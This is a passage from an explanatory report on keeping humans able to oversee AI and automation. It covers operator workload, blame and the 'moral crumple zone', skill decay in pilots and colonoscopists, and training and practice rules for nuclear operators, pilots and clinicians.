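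In both studies, the remote specialists supplemented the bedside staff. Neither result would justify replacing those staff, who can examine the patient and act if the connection fails. The same caution applies to moving a plant's operators to a distant control room. Someone still has to be near enough to close a jammed valve by hand, even though the operators may have every reading on their screens.

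### Designing a job people can do

An employer could provide enough overseers and still give them work that nobody can do well for long. In the A320 experiment, the lone pilots reported more fatigue and boredom during the solo period than before or after it, although their workload was lower. A longer solo period lets the other pilot sleep more but leaves the flying pilot bored and tired for longer, so Rutten, Fischer and colleagues recommend balancing these effects.

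Work design psychologists study how tasks, relationships and responsibilities affect the people doing a job. Faas and colleagues applied SMART, a model from this field, to AI oversight. The model describes good work as stimulating, possible to master, autonomous and connected to other people, with tolerable demands. Their workshop participants wanted a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its results, a meaningful part in the task, and contact with other overseers.

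To meet those wishes, a plant could rotate operators between supervising AI and running equipment themselves, which would break the monotony. A remote centre could seat supervisors together so they can ask each other about odd readings. The workshops didn't measure whether such changes help people catch more errors, but vigilance research gives good reason to expect that people will perform badly on long, uneventful watches.

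Production targets can discourage overseers from acting on their doubts. Suppose a hospital expects a radiologist to clear 30 AI-read scans an hour, at 2 minutes each. Properly checking an output she doubts takes 10 minutes, so three such checks leave her 12 scans short. She can meet the target only by skipping such checks, even if her manager tells her that accuracy comes first. The hospital could remove the penalty by counting each 10-minute check as five scans.

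The A350 crews described the same pressure. One pilot said "the operational pressure was the main factor" in not waking the captain right away about the sick passenger. Others said they would probably have waited longer on a real flight. The pilots also worried that airlines might one day plan flights so tightly that if a colleague's rest were interrupted, the crew could not reach the destination within their legal working hours and would have to divert.

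A person with several duties can also be overloaded when they all become more demanding at once. A lone pilot has to fly, navigate, and talk to air traffic control, the airline and the cabin, tasks that two pilots normally share, and a medical emergency makes all of them harder. Before giving a second job to someone who oversees an AI, an employer should check whether both jobs would get harder in the same emergency. Answering routine emails is fairly harmless because the overseer can drop it, but the plant's emergency telephone would need answering just when overseeing the AI became harder.

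### The moral crumple zone

When a person in such a post misses a failure, others may blame her for an outcome she had little power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

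One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had moved. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and they cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. They made mistakes, but the light had given them a false impression of whether the valve was shut, which was what they most needed to know.

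Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight of AI creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the means. Employers may find this arrangement convenient because naming someone as responsible costs less than adding a second operator.

A serious objection to Elish is that if nobody in particular is responsible, each person can assume that someone else is watching, and after an accident everyone can blame another department. Naming one person gives her a reason to pay attention and lets injured people know who must answer their questions. Aviation has relied on this for decades by making the captain responsible for the flight. An organisation that treated every operator as a victim of the system would also have no way to deal with one who ignored the job.

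In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Arizona. The person employed to supervise the car had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The supervisor had a brake pedal and a view of the road, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for not watching.

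But the Board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers weakly and failing to guard against complacency. Some months before the accident, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but the people who decided that one person should watch a nearly self-sufficient car for hours had more power to prevent the accident than the criminal case suggests.

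The reply therefore justifies naming the overseer, but it applies equally to the manager who sets staffing and the engineer who approves the design. A fair assignment of responsibility holds each of them accountable for the decisions they actually control.

The overseer must have the authority to stop or override the AI without asking first, and her employer must not punish her for a reasonable intervention that turns out to be unnecessary. In the A350 experiment, one first officer said that diverting the aircraft was not his decision, but the captain, who could make it, was away from the controls. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch suggest that the crew discuss diversion airports before the captain leaves. That discussion could be a condition for letting the remaining pilot divert alone. The EU AI Act will require employers to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary authority, but someone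 still has to write down what that authority covers, including during night shifts.

The overseer also needs enough time to intervene, including when several systems fail together, and her employer should allow for her breaks and other duties. If she needs longer than the process allows, the employer has to reduce the number of systems she oversees or install automatic protection, because making her responsible will not help her intervene in time.

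Finally, the operator needs information to judge the AI, including readings that don't pass through it, its known weaknesses and any recent changes to it. It isn't fair to hold her responsible for a fault that none of her instruments showed.

By these standards, the operator with ten columns should be held responsible if she ignores an alarm on one of them while the other nine are running normally. If an update stops all ten and the last one overheats while she is dealing with the others, the manager who assigned her ten columns should be held responsible.

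## How skills weaken or fail to form

To take over from an AI system, an operator needs authority, time, information and the skill to do the work herself. She may have lost that skill through lack of use (skill decay) or never acquired it because AI did the work (never-skilling). The two look the same in an emergency, but a refresher course can restore only a skill she once had.

Researchers also need different evidence for decay and never-skilling. To show decay, they have to measure the same people's unaided performance before and after a period of disuse. To show never-skilling, they have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it, and test both groups with the AI switched off.

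### What fades first, and how fast

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles on trained skills and knowledge that people had stopped using. They measured the loss as d, which, like Hedges' g, is in units of the typical spread of scores. The loss was negligible immediately after training (d = −0.01) but large after more than a year without practice (d = −1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap does worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training.

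People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that demand accuracy than at tasks that demand speed. An operator of the distillation column would therefore probably forget how to work out why two readings disagree before she forgot how to close a valve. Skill also declined more on tasks invented for an experiment than on natural ones, so the average may overstate the loss in real jobs.

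*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, found that people lost more knowledge and skill when they went longer without using it and when the task was more mentally demanding. Losses were also greater for tasks made up of separate steps with a definite end than for continuous ones such as steering. Starting up a chemical unit is a series of separate steps, and an operator who can't remember which valve to open next may get no help from a good feel for the process.

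The speed of the loss is harder to estimate. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) wrote that many procedural skills decline significantly within a few weeks. But *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short periods without practice. Those reviews also grouped the periods into broad bands instead of treating time as continuous. A plant manager therefore cannot use the figure of −1.4 to work out how much skill an operator loses in three months or three years. The figure also describes people who had stopped practising altogether, not an operator who still runs the column by hand for an hour each month.

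Gan and Gan cite a review of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues (2020), which concluded that skill retention depends on the initial training, on practice or refreshers, and on how complex the task is. Employers can do little about the complexity of an emergency, but they can prevent some of the loss through training and practice.

### Airline pilots

Airline pilots are useful to study because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising autopilots. Their automation is conventional rather than AI, so the studies show what happens when any kind of machine takes over tasks that people used to practice.

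In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

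This matches the pattern Arthur and colleagues found, and suggests that a pilot who keeps following the flight in her head may preserve some skill without touching the controls. But the researchers tested each pilot at only one stage of a career and had no record of the same pilots' performance on these tasks years earlier, so they could not measure a decline directly.

Two other studies linked hand-flying skill to recent practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets fly a precision approach by hand, using basic instrument readings without computed steering guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further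 from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

Random selection matters here because volunteers might have been the pilots most confident in their flying. But the pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work. Long-haul pilots fly larger aircraft and may differ in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

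Casner and colleagues compared two kinds of skill in the same pilots and found the physical one, hand-flying, in better condition. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results do not necessarily contradict this, because a pilot can hand-fly well enough to land safely and still be less precise than a colleague who lands every day.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a marker on the screen around anything that looks like an adenoma.

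The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer cancers later. After the clinics introduced the AI, they used it on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial called ACCEPT. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

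| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, but that could be due to chance. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, as often as before, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

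Scimex quoted Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, calling it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The detection rate clearly dropped, but whether AI caused the drop, or whether the doctors lost skill, is much less clear.

### Rival explanations for the drop

The mix of patients differed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. Men have more adenomas, so by the study's figures this should have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. The patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of finding an adenoma in the second period were 0.69 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

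Other differences between patients are harder to rule out. The clinics' records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy in 35% of cases before the clinics introduced AI and 40% afterwards. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. If those patients had fewer adenomas than others of the same age and sex, doctors would have found fewer even if their skill had not declined.

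Workload may also have played a part. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier doctors might have had less time or been more tired. But the study counted diagnostic colonoscopies, and the increase came mainly from capacity freed by the suspension of the screening programme, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. Hurried doctors spend less time examining the bowel as they withdraw the camera, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times.

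Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits. A doctor who has grown used to the marker may look less carefully on days without it, though she could still find the adenomas if she tried. Budzyń and colleagues similarly propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI help.

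When a doctor misses an adenoma, the reason makes no difference to the patient, but the clinic needs to know it to choose the right remedy. A doctor who has stopped searching may need only a reminder, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs practice.

Selection is a weaker explanation. Which days were AI-free depended on the calendar, so doctors could not save difficult patients for the AI. The study also included only doctors who worked in both periods, so the arrival of less able colleagues cannot explain the drop. But a calculation from the study's figures shows that the drop varied widely between clinics.

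| Clinic | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Regression to the mean may account for some of that, because a clinic that finds unusually many adenomas one autumn, partly by luck, will probably find fewer the following winter whatever it does. This helps to explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but not why they fell at all four.

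The drop was also concentrated among the five women, who accounted for about two-thirds of it. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a decline that could be chance. The women's sex is probably not the reason. With so few people, anything else that happened to those five doctors that winter could have affected the result.

The study's most important omission is a comparison with clinics that had no AI during the same months. If their detection rates had also fallen that winter, AI would be an unlikely cause. The colonoscopies done with AI are the nearest substitute, but their results are ambiguous. On AI days in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% in the autumn, although that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less watchful even with AI on, or that winter's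 patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025, replying to letters in the same journal, they and a colleague described the study more appropriately as designed to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

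A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

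The Norwegian study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, three did better at the end than at the start and three did worse. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Their detection rate could therefore have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the study cannot rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

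Several differences could reconcile the two studies. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the Polish drop came from a habit of waiting for the marker, the habit might fade once the marker was gone for good. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a loss confined to the smallest growths. The steady count of advanced adenomas in Poland suggests that the loss there may have been of that kind. AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it.

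A Japanese study makes the habit explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they kept switching between working with and without AI. In the 2,356 non-AI colonoscopies analysed, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53, far more than in Poland or Norway.

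Doctors could have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. The study also did not assign patients to rooms at random. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers say that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow definite conclusions.

Together, the three studies give a clinic reason to measure its doctors' detection rates when they work without AI, because one group of very experienced doctors may have become worse at detection within months. The studies do not justify telling a clinic to expect a six-point drop.

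### Skills that never form

All the Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy long before AI arrived. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, published by the limbic, reports a different concern, raised in an editorial, that trainees could use AI as a crutch and their lack of skill would go unnoticed until the AI was taken away.

AI helps trainees while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. This result does not show what they learned, and the review identifies their later performance without AI as the priority question for research.

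The seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in nearly 40% of patients when they used AI. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, their odds of finding a polyp without AI were about the same in the last phase as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Using AI apparently gave them no lasting gain, even though the two phases were about 17 months apart on average and doctors at that stage might have been expected to improve anyway. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

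A second Polish study, by different researchers, found that AI improved training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easily missed (12.5% against 7.1%), and seem to have spent about a minute longer examining the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to look carefully.

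The statistical analysis treats 6,000 patients as the sample, but for a question about training the sample is six people. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If individual ability varies with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, then more than a quarter of the time two groups of three would differ by at least as much as these did, even if training had no effect. The study shows that people can learn colonoscopy with AI and then work well without it, but it can't show that AI made them better.

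Experiments outside medicine have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the group that had access to the assistant averaged 50%, while the other group averaged 67%. The group with access had finished the tasks slightly faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

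How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code learned little, while those who asked it for explanations, or made sure they understood its output, did much better. But people chose how to use it, so the more curious or able programmers may have both asked better questions and scored higher.

In a larger experiment, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared two AI assistants among nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot solved many more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam where no one had AI. Students who used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers did even better in practice, and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

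Neither experiment shows much about how quickly or how badly AI assistance would impair learning in doctors or plant operators. The programmers had a single session and took the quiz straight afterwards, whereas colonoscopy trainees in the second Polish study each did at least 500 supervised procedures. AI that marks growths on a screen also leaves a trainee more to do than AI that writes a finished program, because the trainee still has to steer the camera, judge the growth and remove it.

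Good results during training are probably poor evidence of learning in safety-critical work too. In both experiments, people did at least as well on the practice tasks with AI as without it, but learned less. A hospital that promotes trainees based on their AI-assisted detection rates could mistake good performance with AI for skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand tasks to AI agents may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts. That is plausible for someone who delegates whole tasks from the start, but their paper does not test it.

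### What is known about process operators

The evidence for process operators is mostly indirect. Rigg and colleagues list chemical operators, along with astronauts and army riflemen, among the groups whose procedural skills are known to fade without practice. This supports the general claim, but it doesn't show how quickly someone who supervises an AI controller all day would lose those skills.

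The published accounts of the Yokkaichi column give no results from asking operators to run it by hand, so they do not fill the gap. A test would not be hard to design. The plant could use a simulator with the AI off to time how long its operators take to return the column to its target level after a sudden change in the weather, and repeat the test each year. Operators at a similar column without AI could take the same test to provide the comparison that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

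Until someone publishes such results, any conclusion about plant operators has to be drawn from other jobs and is shaky. Pilots' hand-flying held up better than thinking skills such as navigation, but an aircraft responds to steering within seconds. A column may take many minutes to respond to a valve, so even controlling it by hand depends heavily on predicting what it will do. An operator's manual control may therefore fade more like a pilot's navigation than a pilot's steering.

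### Skills that can safely lapse

Some skills can be lost safely. Airliners once carried navigators who could work out the aircraft's position from the stars. Airlines stopped maintaining that skill when crews had several independent ways of finding their position, and nobody proposes to bring it back.

In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". When AI reliably marks possible polyps, a doctor may concentrate less on watching every frame and more on exposing the folds of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

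AI can raise the average adenoma detection rate even if clinicians find fewer adenomas when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic that used to find adenomas in 28.4% of patients now finds them in 36.5% with AI on and 22.4% with AI off. If the AI is off 2% of the time, the average is 36.2%. The AI would have to be off more than half of the time for the average to fall below the original 28.4%. The clinic can also postpone most colonoscopies on days when the AI fails.

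This case depends on detection with AI being higher than it was before AI arrived, but in the Polish clinics it was lower. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI arrived, and afterwards in 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. If a loss of vigilance caused the decline, patients were worse off even when the AI was working. If a change in the mix of patients caused it, the figures still support using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become less watchful through using AI on other patients.

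Averages also leave out what the AI cannot detect. In another of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors will end up looking for the AI's markings instead of polyps, and miss growths that it does not mark. Doctors need to be able to spot those growths themselves, even when the AI is working well on everything else. Similarly, air traffic controllers may need to be able to work out flight paths in their heads to notice when a predicted path is wrong, as well as to use a backup system.

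A skill can lapse safely if other equipment or other people can do the task when the AI fails, and if nobody needs the skill to catch the AI's mistakes. On the distillation column, the skill of saving the last few per cent of steam by hand meets both conditions, because a conventional controller can hold the level at a slightly higher cost until the AI is working again. The ability to see that the pressure and temperature readings cannot both be right must be kept, because operators need it to catch the AI's mistakes, even if they rarely use it.

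## How organisations keep the skills in practice

An operator may go years without seeing two readings on a distillation column contradict each other, so ordinary work will not maintain her skill at working out the cause. Her employer has to arrange practice, which looks less worthwhile as the AI system improves.

Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping its staff skilled against the cost of missed errors. With the best automated checker in their example, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% with the weakest. But with the best checker, the organisation saves money by dropping routine practice. When that checker first fails, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% if it had used the weakest checker. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace, but they show why a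 regulator might not leave the amount of practice to the employer.

### Counting shifts and landings

A minimum-practice rule requires people to perform a task a set number of times, or for a set time, to remain qualified. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the August 2026 text of the online Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets such a rule for US power reactor operators. They must do the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. A full-time operator works those 56 or 60 hours in about a week and a half, so the rule mainly affects people who hold a licence but have another job, such as managers and instructors.

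An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work in the position she will fill, under a licensed colleague, before returning. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures.

This keeps operators familiar with the plant's current condition, but seven quiet shifts of watching instruments would satisfy the count. The regulations therefore also require continuous retraining in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination and a yearly operating test. They list what operators must practise, including:

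| Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|
| Starting up and shutting down the reactor | A fault in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction |
| Controlling the feedwater or steam generators by hand during start-up and shutdown | Failure of a nuclear instrument |
| Changing power by 10% or more with the control rods in manual | A control rod in the wrong position |
| Loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater | Loss of a channel in the protection system |

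Operators can practise most of the listed tasks on a simulator that behaves like their plant and has a similar control layout. Senior operators get credit for directing the work, so one of them could complete the list without touching a control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a different programme if the plant has developed it systematically from an analysis of the job.

The fault that most resembles a failing AI controller is listed for practice every two years. A plant that gave a learned controller a larger role would have good reason to practise it every year.

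These rules may soon change, because the commission is revising its regulations on operators' licences (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that the proposal would "add flexibility" in licensing control-room staff, but does not say whether the shift counts would change. The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

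Airline pilots have a much smaller quota. Under the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot may serve on an American airline's crew only after making at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a suitable simulator, in the previous 90 days. A pilot who misses the quota must make three take-offs and three landings under a check pilot, who must certify that the pilot is proficient and can require more manoeuvres first. One take-off must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit approved for the airline.

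Some long-haul pilots rarely land the aircraft because they relieve their colleagues during the cruise. For them, meeting the landing quota in a simulator is a routine chore, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. The rule ensures that these pilots have landed recently, at least in a simulator, but it does not require them to have flown by hand.

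The equivalent rule for smaller commercial operators, eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, requires the captain of a passenger flight to have made the landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Even that wording rules out help from another pilot more clearly than help from an autopilot.

Three landings also involve very little practice. A pilot who switches off the autopilot at 1,000 feet and descends at 700 feet a minute flies by hand for less than a minute and a half before touching down, or a little over four minutes in three landings. Studies of pilots support the general idea that recent practice helps, but neither regulation gives evidence that seven shifts or three landings is the right number.

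### The case of manual flying

Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, citing an increase in handling errors. The agency reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a working group from government and industry recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

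In 2016 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation remained proficient at manual flying. The agency would also have had difficulty finding out how often they flew manually. An airline could collect this data fairly easily, because flight recorders log when the autopilot is on.

The FAA has since required, rather than just encouraged, manual flying practice for some situations. Under a rule that airlines had to follow from 2019, pilots must practise flying by hand in a simulator with an instructor. They must do this at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings like those on Air France Flight 447, and through an instrument departure and arrival. The rule does not set a number of hours to fly by hand on passenger flights.

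Ong and colleagues write that pilots on those flights are encouraged to fly manually when circumstances allow, such as in good weather or when they have little else to do. This adds almost no burden for an airline, apart from some extra work for the other pilot. But pilots get the least practice in the conditions where they would most need the skill.

Manual flying practice may also exercise the wrong skill. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than the mental skills of manual flight. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but still follows the map display and computed steering guidance mainly practises hand control, which fades less. To practise the mental skills, she would also have to turn off the guidance, or work out the aircraft's position before checking the map.

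Pilots can do some of this mental work with the autopilot on. Ong and colleagues describe a procedure in which pilots record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. This might be more useful than the logs that Bainbridge doubted, because comparing the figures with the plan requires a pilot to notice whether fuel is lower than it should be.

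### Simulators and evidence-based training

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. In a simulator, an instructor can fail a pump or an engine without endangering anyone, but she pointed out that faults nobody has thought of can't be simulated. She concluded that training should teach general strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

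Simulator time is expensive. Ong and colleagues report that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, an average of 16 hours a year. An airline with 1,000 pilots training in pairs would need 8,000 simulator hours a year, more than one simulator could provide running 20 hours a day.

Traditional refresher training for pilots repeats a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as an engine failure on take-off. They learn what to expect, so a good result may show only that they prepared for the test. In evidence-based training, which European rules allow airlines to adopt, the airline chooses scenarios using accident reports, flight data and the results of earlier training. Instructors grade broad abilities, including manual control and the use of automation, then spend more time on whatever a pilot did badly.

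A session might begin with an ordinary flight in which the autopilot enters an unexpected mode. The instructor watches whether the crew notice, how they share the work and whether they can continue flying by hand. If they handle the aircraft well but lose track of their position, the rest of the session can focus on navigation. The training is called "evidence-based" because of how airlines choose it, not because a trial has shown that it reduces accidents. Such a trial would be very hard to run because airline accidents are so rare.

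Medicine has better evidence that simulation teaches skills. A 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, found that simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. In deliberate practice, a learner repeats a well-defined task, gets feedback and works on the weak points until reaching a set standard.

The finding supports using simulators to teach a procedure, but gives weaker support for using them to maintain the judgement of an experienced radiologist who works with AI every day. Gan and Gan caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work, and that organisations have to check this for each task. They add that counting course hours does not establish that people have learned.

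### Five proposals for clinicians

Ong and colleagues, who are eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, propose adapting these methods for clinicians who use AI. They base their argument on aviation experience and existing research, and did not run a trial of the proposals.

| Proposal | Nearest existing practice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum amount of work without AI | Colonoscopy clinics that had AI only on some days or in some rooms | Conflicting results |
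| Regular tests of clinicians' accuracy | Britain's diabetic eye screening programme tests the people who grade its images | In routine use there; proposed for other clinicians |
| Unannounced breaks from AI | Simulator sessions in which airline automation fails | Proposed |
| Simulated AI failures | Occasional emergency drills for eye surgeons | Simulation works for specific skills; its use for AI failures is proposed |
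| Basic skills before access to AI | Training as it was before AI | Indirect and mixed |

The results from the colonoscopy clinics bear directly on requirements for minimum unaided practice, although the clinics were not trying to maintain skills. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, a higher share than any hospital is likely to require. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also kept working both with and without AI, and their detection did not fall. How carefully doctors search may therefore matter more than how many unaided cases they do. Feedback on missed growths might improve their searching more than a quota would.

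Regular testing at least shows whether there is a problem. Ong and colleagues point out that developers test AI systems constantly, while few doctors face a comparable test after they qualify as specialists. Image graders in the British diabetic eye screening programme are an exception. The programme tests them regularly to make their grading more accurate and consistent.

Ong and colleagues also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of over-reliance. However, the same agreement rate can reflect good or poor judgement. If an AI system is right on 990 of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who disagrees with it ten times might have caught all ten errors, or missed them all and overruled ten correct outputs. Only confirmed diagnoses can distinguish the two, so the no-AI cases that Ong and colleagues propose as a baseline would be more informative.

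Unannounced breaks from the AI test whether people are ready for an unexpected failure. A radiologist who knows that the AI will be off on Tuesday can prepare by resting and clearing her diary. The simulated failures would add cases in which the AI stays on but is wrong, so that clinicians practise deciding when to trust, question or override it. Afterwards, they would discuss those decisions with an instructor.

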